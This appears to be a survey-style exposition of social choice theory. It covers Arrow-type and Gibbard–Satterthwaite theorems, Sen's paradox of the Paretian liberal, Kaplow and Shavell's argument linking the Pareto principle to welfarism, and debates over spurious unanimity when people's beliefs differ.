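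Their result generalises a trade-off from Campbell and Kelly's *t or 1 − t* (1993). For a given fraction t, either somebody dictates over at least a fraction t of the options, or the rule fixes at least a fraction 1 − t of the ordered pairs. Suppose t is one half, there are at least four options, and nobody dictates over half of them. Then each option whose order isn't already fixed shares its block with fewer than half of the others. More than half of its comparisons are therefore with options in other blocks, and no evaluator can influence those comparisons.

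With two evaluators, three options and no ties, there are 6³⁶ possible ranking rules. By Mossel's version of Wilson's classification, only 94 of them satisfy independence. Six of these always return the same ranking. Another 84 keep one option permanently first or last and let the evaluators' preferences determine the order of the other two. The remaining four always copy or always reverse one evaluator's ranking. Adding weak non-imposition to independence leaves only these four, while adding pairwise unanimity instead leaves only the two dictatorships, which copy one evaluator's ranking.

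### Rules that choose one winner

The *Muller–Satterthwaite theorem* is a similar result for choice rules. It applies to rules that select a single winner from three or more options for every profile of rankings without ties. If every option wins at some profile and the rule satisfies Maskin monotonicity, then the rule is a dictatorship, which here means that the same evaluator's favourite always wins.

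These assumptions already imply that the rule is efficient. Endriss shows that they also imply a substitute for independence: if x wins at one profile, then y can't win at any profile where everyone compares x and y in the same way. Suppose y wins at such a profile. At both profiles, raise x and y to the top two places in every ranking, keeping their order, and put the other options below them in some fixed order. No option moves past x at the first profile or past y at the second, so by Maskin monotonicity x and y both keep winning. But the two profiles are now identical and the rule selects only one winner, so this is impossible.

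The rest of the proof follows the argument for Arrow's theorem. A group is now decisive over x against y if y can't win when all its members prefer x to y. Suppose a group G is decisive over x against y. Let its members rank x first, y second and z third, let everyone else rank y above both x and z, and let everyone rank all other options below these three. G prevents y from winning, and efficiency excludes z and the other options, so x wins. The substitute for independence then makes G decisive over x against z as well.

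If some options can never win, a rule can avoid dictatorship. For example, a committee could take a majority vote between a and b, with a fixed way to break ties, and ignore the other options. This rule is Maskin monotonic, but it elects a or b even when everyone prefers c. Inverse dictatorship isn't possible here, because a rule that elects one evaluator's last choice isn't Maskin monotonic. If she moves the winner up, another option becomes her last choice and wins instead.

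The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in 1973 and 1975, replaces Maskin monotonicity with strategy-proofness. Since strategy-proofness implies Maskin monotonicity for these rules, the theorem follows from the Muller–Satterthwaite theorem.

Plurality voting isn't a dictatorship, for example, so some voters must sometimes be able to gain by misreporting their preferences. Endriss illustrates this with numbers loosely based on Florida in the 2000 US presidential election. Bush is the first choice of 49% of voters, Gore of 40% and Nader of 11%, and Nader's supporters prefer Gore to Bush. Bush wins if everyone votes honestly, but Gore wins with 51% if Nader's supporters vote for him instead.

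Neither theorem assumes efficiency, so a group can't make its rule strategy-proof by tolerating some inefficient choices. The group would have to prevent all but two options from ever winning, accept a dictator, or give up some other assumption, such as the requirement of a single winner.

### Which condition is to blame?

The political scientist William Riker took Arrow's theorem as proof that populist democracy, or government by the will of the people, is impossible. Most other responses reject one of the theorem's conditions.

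Cato and Sekiguchi note that the spreading argument, which relies on unanimity, is known as the main cause of Arrow's result. But their own results suggest that unanimity is not to blame, because dropping it leaves only constant ties, inverse dictators and comparisons fixed in advance. Amartya Sen has objected to unanimity on moral grounds, because it lets preferences override considerations such as rights and people's motives. This may be a good reason to reject the condition, but rejecting it doesn't lead to an attractive rule that satisfies the other conditions.

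It can be reasonable to exclude some profiles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three bears share a pot of porridge. Papa likes it as hot as possible, Mama as cold as possible, and Baby prefers warm to hot and hot to cold. Majority voting ranks warm first, hot second and cold last. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting always produces a ranking if the number of voters is odd and their preferences are *single-peaked* along a common line, like people's preferences about where on a street to put a public facility. Excluding other profiles works well when the options differ mainly in one respect, but an election needs a result whatever the voters want. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (Holliday and Kelley 2021) points out that we can't expect constitutions to reject all the ballots when they fail some mathematical condition.

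James Buchanan criticised Arrow for expecting groups to have transitive preferences as individuals do. Arrow replied that transitivity prevents the final choice from depending on the path that leads to it. Charles Plott later showed that transitive strict preferences are enough for this, but requiring only these leads to Gibbard's oligarchies. Even a ban on cycles of strict preference can give some voter a veto. Holliday and Kelley cite a 1977 theorem by Julian Blau and Rajat Deb that this happens when there are at least as many options as voters and the rule satisfies independence, treats all options alike and never counts extra support against an option.

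Sen attributed Arrow's result to how little information rankings contain. Knowing how strongly each person feels isn't enough, because the group must also be able to compare one person's strength of feeling with another's. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed replacing rankings with grades such as "good" and "acceptable". If an odd number of people grade the options, ranking the options by median grade satisfies versions of all Arrow's conditions adapted to grades. These include unanimity, since x has a higher median than y if everyone gives x the higher grade. But the method needs people to mean roughly the same thing by each grade. Michael Morreau has shown that if their standards may differ greatly, grades contain no more information than rankings, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

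When rankings are the only input, the strongest case is against independence. Holliday and Kelley compare two profiles:

| | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Evaluator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile A | a, b, c | b, a, c | a, b, c |
| Profile B | a, b, c | b, c, a | c, a, b |

At both profiles, two evaluators prefer a to b and one prefers b to a. It is reasonable to rank a above b at profile A, and independence would then require the same at profile B. But the three options have symmetrical positions at profile B, so a rule that treats evaluators alike and options alike would also have to rank b above c and c above a. To avoid this cycle, the rule cannot rank a above b even at profile A, where everyone ranks c last. This argument doesn't use unanimity. It requires only that the resulting strict preferences don't form cycles, which is weaker than requiring a full ranking.

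Holliday and Kelley propose that the advantage of a over b should depend only on how voters compare those two, but that the advantage a needs to rank above b may depend on the other options. One such rule ranks x above y when x covers y, using a version of the covering relation that defines the uncovered set. It ranks a above b at profile A and leaves all three options unranked at profile B. It also respects every unanimous preference but leaves many other pairs unranked.

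Arrow defended independence with the example of a candidate who dies after the votes are in, arguing that the choice among the survivors shouldn't depend on what voters thought of the dead candidate. But the voters' preferences stay the same in this example, whereas independence compares profiles in which preferences differ. Arrow also argued that a group can't observe preferences about options that aren't available. Gerry Mackie replied that independence excludes information about available options too. Nader was on the ballot in 2000, and voters' opinions of him were as easy to observe as their opinions of Bush and Gore.

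Information about a third option may also be relevant to fairness. Marc Fleurbaey considers two people with different baskets of fruit. To tell whether either envies the other, we need to know how each compares the present division with one in which they swap baskets. Under independence, the group can't use those comparisons to rank the present division against some other proposal.

Iain McLean defends independence on more practical grounds, arguing that rules without it are grossly open to manipulation. The Borda count, for example, lets voters help their favourite by ranking its main rival last. But by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, every non-dictatorial rule that always picks a single winner, and under which at least three different options can win, is open to some manipulation. A group that gives up independence therefore has to compare how easily voters can manipulate the remaining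 rules.

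## Can respecting unanimous preferences conflict with individual rights?

Amartya Sen's moral objection to unanimity grew out of a theorem about private choices. People sometimes call majority voting illiberal because it would let a majority decide what colour someone paints her own walls. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) found that respecting unanimous preferences can also conflict with individual rights. If a rule gives two people just one protected choice each, then for some preferences it must either override one of those choices or go against a preference everyone shares.

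### The prude and the lewd

Sen's example has two people, a prude and a lewd person, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Either the prude reads it (option a), the lewd person reads it (b), or nobody does (c). The prude would most like nobody to read it, but she would rather read it herself than let him enjoy it. The lewd person would rather read it than have nobody read it, but he would most like her to read it.

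| | Prude | Lewd person |
|---|---|---|
| First | c | a |
| Second | a | b |
| Third | b | c |

Options a and c differ only in whether the prude reads the book, and b and c only in whether the lewd person does. If each of them decides about their own reading, then:

1. c ranks above a, because the prude prefers not to read it.
2. b ranks above c, because the lewd person prefers to read it.
3. a ranks above b, because both prefer it. This step uses pairwise unanimity.

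The result is a cycle, so each option ranks below another. Choosing a overrides the prude about her own reading, choosing c overrides the lewd person about his, and choosing b gives both of them something they like less than a.

An aggregation rule must sometimes produce a cycle of strict social preferences if it accepts every profile of individual preferences, satisfies pairwise unanimity, and makes each of two people decisive over at least one pair of options, whichever option in the pair they prefer. Unlike Arrow's theorem, this result doesn't assume independence or require the rule to produce a full ranking.

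The proof has three cases. If both people are decisive over the same pair, they may want opposite things. If their pairs share one option, the book example applies. Otherwise, person 1 decides between x and y, and person 2 between z and w. Let person 1 rank the options w, x, y, z, let person 2 rank them y, z, w, x, and let everyone else also prefer w to x and y to z. Then x ranks above y, y above z, z above w, and w above x. In *Theory Sen*, Gammie has written out the theorem in a form that a computer can check. According to Mapping Ignorance, a science blog, the philosopher Hun Chung has extended it to people who describe the options differently, a difference some had hoped would soften the conflict.

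### Giving up a right by agreement

The prude gains nothing by insisting on her right, because if she refuses the book, the lewd person will read it, which is the outcome she likes least. In 1974 Allan Gibbard proposed that people should be able to waive such rights. Once the prude waives hers, the other two comparisons give the ranking a, b, c. In practice, the two could sign a contract under which she reads the book and he does not.

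Chang (2000) defends this solution in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* on the grounds that freedom of contract is itself an important liberal right. Forbidding this contract would stop two adults from making a deal they both want.

Sen agreed that people should generally be free to trade such rights, but did not think this solved the problem. One reason is that the lewd person can't easily check that the prude reads the book. Chang answers that this makes the outcome in which the prude reads it harder to achieve, but no worse. Sen also pointed out that the two may not want the deal. The lewd person may decide that the prude's reading is none of his business, although it would please him.

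In that case, whether both people still prefer a depends on how preference is defined. If it is defined by what people would choose, the lewd person no longer prefers a to b, so there is no unanimous preference to violate. If it is defined by what would make people happier, both still prefer a, and the lewd person's scruples leave them with an outcome they both rank lower. Chang favours the first definition because, when someone has considered a benefit and declined it, others have little reason to press it on him.

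Under Gibbard's proposal, unanimous preferences override a right whenever the two conflict, which Sen found hard to justify. Chang replies that a person's right gives way only to something that the same person wants more. This reply is convincing for a right to leave a book unread. But some liberals think people should not be able to trade away certain rights, such as the right to leave a job, and they can't use Gibbard's solution for those rights.

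### Rights as permissions

The philosopher Robert Nozick held that a right lets its holder fix some feature of the world, rather than placing a demand on the social ranking. The group can then use a social ranking to choose among the remaining options, "if there are any choices left to make!" If the prude leaves the book alone and the lewd person reads it, no choices are left. The group never has to rank c against a, so no cycle arises.

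Another result of Gibbard's supports this view. Suppose two neighbours can each paint their front door white or yellow. One wants the doors to match and the other wants them to differ. A ranking that respects each neighbour's preferences about their own door then contains a cycle, even if it isn't required to respect unanimous preferences, because at every combination of colours one of the two would rather repaint. If the rights are only permissions, no contradiction arises, because each neighbour can still paint their own door, although one of them will dislike the result.

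The outcome depends on the order in which people act as well as on what they are permitted to do. If someone offers the book to the lewd person first, he reads it, because he knows that the prude would leave it unread. If the prude gets the first offer, she reads it herself, because she knows that he will read it if she declines. This gives a, which both prefer to b, without any contract. Sen's condition requires more than freedom from interference, because this outcome violates it even though nobody has interfered with the prude. The condition excludes a whenever she prefers c to a and c is possible.

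When the lewd person chooses first, though, the outcome is b, even though both people prefer a. Treating rights as permissions therefore removes the cycle but not the conflict with unanimity. Nozick accepted that conflict and applied unanimity only to the options that people's rights leave open.

### Ignoring preferences about other people's lives

Sen concluded that unanimity should sometimes give way to individual rights. The prude and the lewd person agree on a over b only because each cares more about what the other reads than about their own reading. If the group counts only what each wants for their own reading, the prude shouldn't read the book and the lewd person should, so b is best.

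People can also avoid the conflict by not insisting that all their preferences count. If the lewd person doesn't want his preference for a over b to count, because it concerns somebody else's reading, then unanimity no longer applies to that pair, and the remaining comparisons rank the options b, c, a. Suzumura proved in 1978 that one such liberal person is enough to make rights and unanimity compatible. Chang adds that it can be a different person each time, as long as someone objects on liberal grounds whenever a conflict would otherwise arise.

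However, a rule that must accept every profile can't assume such a person exists. Relying on one is especially awkward for philosophical republicans, who think that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will. On that view, a freedom that lasts only while the neighbours are tolerant is not worth much. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* argues that this kind of freedom is formally very similar to Sen's and faces the same paradox, but that republicans can't easily escape it by restricting people's preferences.

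The rule could instead ignore meddlesome preferences whether or not people want it to. Somebody would then have to decide which preferences are meddlesome, and rankings don't show people's motives. A woman who wants her neighbour to stop smoking may disapprove of smoking, or the smoke may be coming through her wall. Chang also objects that if the group rejects a deal that both people want and that harms nobody else, it is in effect telling them which of their wishes should matter to them.

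### Unanimity and welfarism

Sen later developed a wider objection. *Welfarism* is the view that the goodness of a state of affairs depends only on each person's well-being, or utility, and increases with it. Utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's utility, is one version, but a welfarist may also care about how equally people share it. Sen called the Pareto principle a "weak form of welfarism" because it makes all other information unnecessary when everyone's utility ranks two options the same way.

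An example from Sen, with illustrative numbers, shows what welfarism leaves out. Suppose a poor person has a utility of 4 and a rich person has 10. Taxing the rich person would change these to 7 and 8. Letting the poor person torture the rich one would produce the same utilities, if the poor person were sadistic enough. A welfarist has to judge the two policies equally good, since each person is equally well off under both.

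Pairwise unanimity doesn't require this, because neither person strictly prefers one policy to the other. But if the torture left each of them slightly better off than the tax, unanimity would require the group to rank the torture higher. This sounds terrible, but the victim would also prefer the torture to the tax, so it is unclear on whose behalf the group should reject that ranking.

When victims do object, unanimity is much safer than welfarism as a whole. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a small minority whose mere presence disgusts a prejudiced majority. If the majority is large enough, adding up utilities may favour removing the minority. R. M. Hare, a utilitarian, replied that no actual persecutors have had desires strong enough to outweigh their victims' suffering. Chang answers that the desires needn't be especially strong if there are enough persecutors for each victim.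 The unanimity principle never supports removal, because the minority opposes it.

### From unanimity to welfarism

Sen's criticism assumes that someone can accept a little welfarism without accepting all of it. The legal economists Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, argued that this is impossible. They considered methods that give every state of the world a score, and one of their examples was a method that values making the punishment fit the crime. The argument runs as follows:

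1. If the score depends on anything besides people's utilities, then some two states give everyone the same utility but have different scores. For example, punishments might fit the crime in the first state but not in the second, and the first might score higher.
2. Give everyone in the second state a little more of some good that they all want, such as money. Now everyone prefers the second state.
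3. If the extra amount is small enough, the first state still has the higher score. The method therefore ranks it above a state that everyone prefers.

The last step assumes *continuity*, which means a very small change in the amount of this good can change the score only very slightly.

The loss to everyone can be large. Suppose that a method adds up the utility of 1,000 people and then adds 5 points if punishments fit the crime. If an extra pound is always worth 0.001 points to each person, the method will favour fitting punishments even if they leave each person £4.99 worse off. Doubling the bonus roughly doubles this amount. If people want punishments to fit the crime, their utilities already include this, so the bonus gives fitting punishments more weight than people's own preferences do.

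Kaplow and Shavell concluded that anyone who accepts the Pareto principle must give no weight to fairness. Sen had faced a similar conflict and chosen to limit the Pareto principle instead. Kaplow and Shavell's theorem doesn't settle which response is right, because it proves only that a continuous method can't combine the Pareto principle with any weight on fairness.

### Can fairness come second?

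Chang responds by giving up continuity and letting unanimity take priority over fairness. Fairness is needed to settle conflicts of interest, and there is no conflict when everyone prefers the same option. Kaplow and Shavell had accused believers in fairness of following rules for their own sake. Chang's version of fairness avoids this charge because it matters only when someone wants to invoke it.

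Following unanimity on every pair where it applies and fairness on the rest can produce a cycle. In the book example, rights rank the options b, c, a, and unanimity puts a above b, so this method produces the original cycle. Another rule avoids the cycle by placing the fairest option, together with everything that everyone likes at least as much, above all the other options. It then ranks the options within each of these two groups by total utility. In the example, the fairest option is b. Both people prefer a to b, but the lewd person likes c less than b, so the ranking is a, b, c. This rule would put b above c even if the prude's distress far outweighed the lewd person's pleasure, whereas a utilitarian ranking would then put c above b.

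This rule never opposes a unanimous preference. If everyone prefers one option to another, the preferred option has the higher total utility, and it can't be in the lower part while the other is in the upper part. Chang proposes two rules that also divide the options relative to the fairest one. They produce complete, transitive rankings and satisfy the Pareto principle, but they violate continuity and independence.

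Kaplow and Shavell find such rules odd because a trivial change can alter the whole basis of a decision. They compare two policies that benefit everyone except one person, who ends up a penny better off under the first and a penny worse off under the second, and ask why fairness should matter only in the second case. Chang replies that only the second policy imposes a loss on one person for the sake of others. The distinction is real, but it is hard to believe that so much depends on a penny, especially when the others could pay the loser two pence to agree.

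Whether these rules are welfarist depends on what welfarism means. The rule above uses fairness to pick out one option, but after that only utilities matter, so two options that give everyone the same utility always tie. In a comment on the 2001 article, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) accepted its proof for a society with one fixed set of utilities. They objected that social choice theorists also require a welfarist method to rank utilities in the same way whatever utilities people have. Proving that unanimity leads to welfarism in this fuller sense requires further assumptions, such as transitivity and independence, which they regard as strong.

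In a reply under the same title, Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agreed with the technical point but called it irrelevant to their purpose. They argued that policy-makers and philosophers use ideas of fairness that distinguish between two states even when each person has the same utility in both. Someone who thinks punishments should fit the crime would not be satisfied with a rule that always treats such states as equally good.

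Using fairness only to break exact ties in total utility would favour fitting punishments over unfitting ones without ever opposing a unanimous preference, but an extra penny for one person would be enough to reverse the decision. Chang's approach works better for rights that somebody can invoke or waive. If everyone, including victims and offenders, prefers a system in which punishments don't fit the crime, nobody has a complaint of unfairness. Anyone who still thinks that system is worse has to reject the unanimous preference.

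## Should a unanimous preference count when people's beliefs and reasons conflict?

People often prefer the same option because they expect different things from it. Two countries may both prefer war to a settlement because each is confident of winning. Fleurbaey (2020) uses this example in *Philippe Mongin 1950–2020* to explain what Mongin, a French philosopher and economist, called *spurious unanimity*. Respect for unanimity leads to an appealing theory of collective choice when everyone accepts the same probabilities, but the theory fails when they don't.

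### Harsanyi's theorem

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) considered lotteries with probabilities that everyone accepts, such as a fair coin toss between two policies. Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Unlike a ranking of outcomes, these utilities also show what risks a person would take to get a better outcome. Society also ranks lotteries by expected utility, using its own utility function.

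Harsanyi proved that if such a society satisfies Pareto indifference, it must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of individual utilities. If it also follows unanimous strict preferences, it can use nonnegative weights.

If two lotteries give each person the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent between them, so society must value them equally. The social value of a lottery therefore depends only on the list of individual expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is halfway between her values for the two, and society's is halfway between its own two values. With a biased coin, each of these is an average weighted by the coin's probabilities. A formula that turns lists of individual utilities into social values and always preserves these averages has to be a weighted sum.

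The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Economists also dispute whether it supports utilitarianism, since doubling the numbers in someone's utility function doesn't change her preferences.

### Ann and Bob's gamble

In real decisions, people usually have to form their own probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage extended expected utility to such cases in 1954. In his theory, a person's preferences among uncertain options reveal both a utility for each outcome and a probability for each state of the world.

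Suppose Ann and Bob have to choose between a sure outcome, z, and a gamble that gives x in state 1 and y in state 2.

| | Ann | Bob | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of state 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Utility of x | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Utility of y | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Utility of z | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Value of the gamble, from the figures above | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Both prefer the gamble, because each expects to get the outcome they like. But a group that averages their probabilities and their utilities prefers z. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa described a similar conflict in 1968, with a panel of experts in place of Ann and Bob, and thought the decision-maker should follow the averages.

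If the group weights both people's utilities equally, its probability for state 1 doesn't matter. In either state, the gamble gives one person 1 and the other 0, for a total of 1, while z gives them a total of 1.2. The group therefore knows in advance that if it takes the gamble, it will wish it had chosen z.

Unequal weights can reverse this result, but only if the group favors the same person on both beliefs and utilities. Let p be the group's probability for state 1 and w the weight it gives to Ann's utility, with 1 − w for Bob's. The gamble is then worth pw + (1 − p)(1 − w). If the group adopts Ann's probability of 0.8, it must also give her utility more than two thirds of the weight to prefer the gamble to z. If both people instead value z at 0.79, they still prefer the gamble, but a group whose probability lies between theirs can agree only by giving one person's utility more than 98%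 of the weight. As the value of z approaches 0.8, the group must come closer to adopting one person's beliefs and utilities entirely.

### The impossibility theorems

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that this problem is general, and Mongin proved a version for Savage's theory in 1995. The theorems concern a group that ranks options by expected utility, using one probability for each event and one utility for each outcome. If people's beliefs and tastes differ enough, such a group can respect every unanimous strict preference only under some form of dictatorship. Metschl gives a precise version in *Agents in Discord. On Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty*. One person's utilities become the group's if nobody's probabilities are a weighted average of other people's, and one person's probabilities become the group's if nobody's utilities are a mixture of other people's.

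Strong Pareto excludes even dictatorship, because a group that copies Ann can't follow Bob's preference when she is indifferent.

Harsanyi thought that rational people with the same information would hold the same beliefs, so any disagreement should disappear once they share what they know. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if people start with the same probabilities and their current probabilities are common knowledge, then their current probabilities must be equal. But people may start with different probabilities, and as Metschl notes, groups often have to decide before the evidence is conclusive.

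Adding up each person's expected utility does respect unanimity here, since the gamble scores 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 and z scores 1.2. More generally, if everyone expects more utility from one option than from another, that option has the higher total. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because the total doesn't correspond to a single probability and a single utility function. In state 1 it gives Ann's utility a weight of 0.8 and Bob's a weight of 0.2, and in state 2 it reverses the weights. The group therefore ranks x above y in state 1 and below y in state 2, although Ann and Bob each rank x and y the same way in both states.

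In *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, Mongin and Pivato (2019) discuss how, under such weights, the people who thought a state most likely count for most once it occurs. People who predicted badly may be less prepared and need more help, even if one might defend the weights as a reward for good predictions. It also seems odd for fairness to depend on whose forecast turned out to be right.

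### Partial agreement about probabilities

Perhaps the trouble comes from requiring exact probabilities. Someone might instead use a range of probabilities, and prefer one option to another only if it has higher expected utility at every probability in the range. Eric Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that a group of such people can respect every unanimous preference and give weight to everyone only if their ranges overlap. So the group can do both if Ann thinks the probability of state 1 is between 0.5 and 0.8 and Bob thinks it is between 0.2 and 0.6.

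Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, extends this to people who find some probabilities more plausible than others. Each person assigns every probability p a number c(p), which is zero for the probabilities she finds most plausible and larger for less plausible ones. She considers an option f at least as good as g if, for every p, the expected utility of f plus c(p) is at least the expected utility of g. An implausible probability can therefore count against f only if f does much worse than g under it.

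In this model, if the group's preferences have the same form as its members' and respect every unanimous preference, the group can give everyone some weight only if at least one probability is among the most plausible for everyone. If Ann finds 0.50 the most plausible value and Bob finds 0.51 the most plausible, the group must ignore one of them, even if their beliefs overlap broadly and each considers the other's value almost as plausible. The theorem assumes that for each person there are two outcomes between which she has a preference and everyone else is indifferent.

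Nakamura also shows that two weaker conditions lead to the same result. The group must respect unanimous preferences about outcomes that are certain, and it must follow each person's preferences about gambles that affect only that person. The second condition resembles the rights in Sen's theorem, and it causes difficulty when people's beliefs differ. Suppose an outside bookmaker offers Ann a bet that wins her £1 in state 1 and costs her £2 in state 2. She thinks state 1 has a probability of 0.8, so she expects to gain 40p. The bookmaker offers Bob the same bet with the states swapped. He thinks state 2 has a probability of 0.8, so he also expects to gain 40p. A group that uses a single probability for state 1 can approve Ann's bet only if that probability is more than two thirds, and Bob's only if it is less than one third, so it cannot approve both.

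Neither bet involves opposed tastes, since Ann wants more money and Bob has no stake in her bet. The conflict with expected utility can therefore arise even when people don't agree for opposite reasons.

### Mongin's argument

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), Mongin argues that unanimity shouldn't bind an observer even if the impossibility theorems could be avoided. He first separates the Pareto principle from other principles that make it look more convincing than it is.

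The Pareto principle is distinct from democratic consent. Tactical voting might lead an electorate to vote unanimously for a candidate whom some voters rank last. Democracy requires that the candidate take office, but the Pareto principle doesn't apply, because the voters agree in their votes but not in their preferences. The Pareto principle also differs from the principle that society should choose whatever makes everyone better off, because people don't always prefer what is better for them. A smoker, for example, may prefer to keep smoking while knowing that quitting would be better.

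Mongin thinks preference on its own carries little weight. My preferring books to gymnastics doesn't show that I should read instead of exercising, or that society should spend more on libraries, and Mongin doesn't see why this should change when everyone has the same taste. This argument is somewhat hasty, because if everyone would rather have a library than a gym, someone who insists on the gym needs to explain who would benefit from it. But they could answer that people have overlooked something, such as the effect on their health.

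Mongin concludes that an observer must look at people's reasons as well as their preferences. If people share the same reasons, the observer can adopt them. If their reasons conflict, those reasons give the observer no basis for choosing a side, and adopting the shared preference would mean endorsing one set of reasons over the other. The unanimous preference then supports neither the preferred option nor the alternative.

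Mongin's example is a bridge between a poor country and its rich, fast-growing neighbour. An international organisation will pay for the bridge if the people of the poor country want it. Some of them expect the bridge to bring in so many goods, people and techniques that their old way of life will disappear, and they look forward to this. The others love the old way of life, but think their country is too small to interest the neighbour's businesses, so they expect the bridge only to make life a little more convenient. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin thinks the organisation shouldn't treat this as a reason to fund it.

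Such agreements are easy to construct. Suppose two people rank two outcomes in opposite ways, and the first thinks an event more likely than not while the second thinks it less likely than not. A gamble gives the first person's favourite outcome if the event happens and the second person's if it doesn't. Both prefer this gamble to the one with the outcomes exchanged. In Savage's theory, events can always be divided into smaller ones, so any difference between two people's probabilities is enough to produce such an event.

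### Conflicting reasons without uncertainty

Mongin thinks unanimity can be spurious even when everyone knows what will happen. Suppose everyone knows the bridge will destroy the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. The "cynics" want the old ways gone and regret the added comfort, because they expect the poor to demand more political power. The "sentimentalists" want the comfort and regret the loss of the old ways. Both groups support the bridge because they think its good effect outweighs its bad one, but they disagree about which effect is good.

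This version of the argument would count against many ordinary agreements. When a woman swaps her banana for a man's apple, each would rather have both fruits, so what one dislikes about the trade is the other's reason for making it. Political compromises are similar. Metschl cites a case from the philosopher Isaac Levi, in which a Catholic and a communist would both rather have public health insurance that leaves out abortion than have none. Their reasons differ, but it would be strange to say that their agreement gives a government no reason to adopt the plan.

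Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, explain why differences in belief are more troubling than differences in taste. In one of their examples, two people each have an apple and a banana. One likes apples twice as much as bananas, and the other likes bananas twice as much as apples, so they swap. In another, two people each have a dollar and bet on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. One gives this a probability of 2/3 and the other gives it 1/3, so each expects to finish with about $1.33. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but the bettors can both expect to gain only if at least one of them has the probability wrong, while the swap can benefit both people without either being mistaken.

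The contrast depends on what probabilities are. If a probability is only part of a mathematical description of someone's preferences, it can't be mistaken, and the bet is as good as the swap. Gilboa and colleagues accept that this view is coherent, but point out that people ask experts for probabilities and criticise each other's probabilities, but don't usually treat tastes in fruit this way. At the other extreme, if reasonable people could always measure the correct probability, they would never disagree for long and the problem wouldn't arise. Many important questions, such as whether a war will break out next year, lie between these extremes.

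### The case for respecting people's own judgments

An observer who overrules Ann and Bob has to rely on a view that neither of them holds. Ann thinks the averages understate the chance of state 1, and Bob thinks they overstate it. As Metschl points out, the two may stand by their choice even when they know they disagree about almost everything behind it. If the gamble affects only them, this is a strong reason to let them take it, just as Nehring would let two investors decline a project for conflicting reasons.

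Letting people do something is different from ranking it as the better outcome. One can think adults should be free to bet on the price of oil without thinking their bets make society better off. The distinction resembles Nozick's view of rights as permissions, and it doesn't affect most of Mongin's argument, which is about what an observer should prefer. It also explains why the bridge seems harder to defend than the bet. The international organisation can't just let people act, because it has to decide whether to pay for the bridge.

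Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse defend unanimity on more philosophical grounds. Many critics of unanimity under uncertainty still accept it for final outcomes, once people know which state has occurred. Hild, Jeffrey and Risse argue that there are no final outcomes. If Ann gets a certain job, for example, it is still uncertain what the job will be like and how long it will last. If disagreement about the future makes unanimity worthless for gambles, it should also make it worthless for "outcomes" like this one, and the principle would then apply to almost nothing.

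Mongin finds this objection powerful, but takes it as a further reason to doubt the principle, even where the outcomes seem certain. The objection shows that no sharp line separates gambles from outcomes, but not that all agreements are equally good evidence. Ann and Bob's agreement depends completely on a known disagreement about state 1, whereas two people who both want clean water probably agree about most of what it will do for them.

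### Counting agreement only where beliefs agree

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, keep the unanimity condition but apply it to fewer cases. They illustrate why with two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting, and −5 to losing, which is fatal, so each prefers to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is more than 5/6. They can't both have such a good chance, so they would never agree to fight if they held the same beliefs. The paper argues only that society shouldn't use the gentlemen's agreement to justify the duel, not that society should forbid it.

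Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's *restricted Pareto condition* applies only to options for which everyone agrees on the probability of each possible outcome. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, society must be too. They prove that in Savage's framework, a society that ranks options by expected utility meets this condition exactly when its utilities are a weighted sum of individual utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of individual probabilities, where the probability weights add up to 1.

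The result for utilities is Harsanyi's theorem again. The result for probabilities is more surprising, since the condition doesn't apply to options about which people's beliefs differ. The proof starts with an event that everyone thinks has a probability of one half. Everyone is then indifferent to swapping the outcome they get if the event happens with the outcome they get if it doesn't. Society must be indifferent too, so it must also give the event a probability of one half. Because one can divide events as finely as one likes, this is enough to show that society's probability for any event is a weighted sum of the individuals' probabilities for it.

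The theorem doesn't guarantee that everyone counts, because it allows some weights to be zero or even negative unless further conditions exclude this. But it does show that a government can't use the earlier impossibility theorems as an excuse for ignoring minorities, which was one of the authors' concerns.

However, the restriction is severe. It does not protect Ann's private bet with the bookmaker, because she and Bob disagree about the probability of state 1. If society averages their probabilities, it ranks her bet below no bet, even though she wants to make it and nobody else in the group has a stake in it.

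### Asking for one belief that would justify everyone

Levi proposed counting a person's preference only if it is *robust*, meaning that she would still have it if she kept her own utilities but adopted the probabilities of anyone else in the group. Ann's preference for the gamble isn't robust, because the gamble would be worth only 0.2 to her under Bob's probabilities.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler propose a weaker requirement. Their *no-betting Pareto condition* counts an agreement if everyone the choice affects prefers the option and there is at least one probability assignment under which they would all still prefer it. Nobody has to hold that belief. Ann prefers the gamble to z only if state 1 has a probability above 0.6, and Bob only if it has a probability below 0.4. No single belief satisfies both conditions, so their agreement doesn't count.

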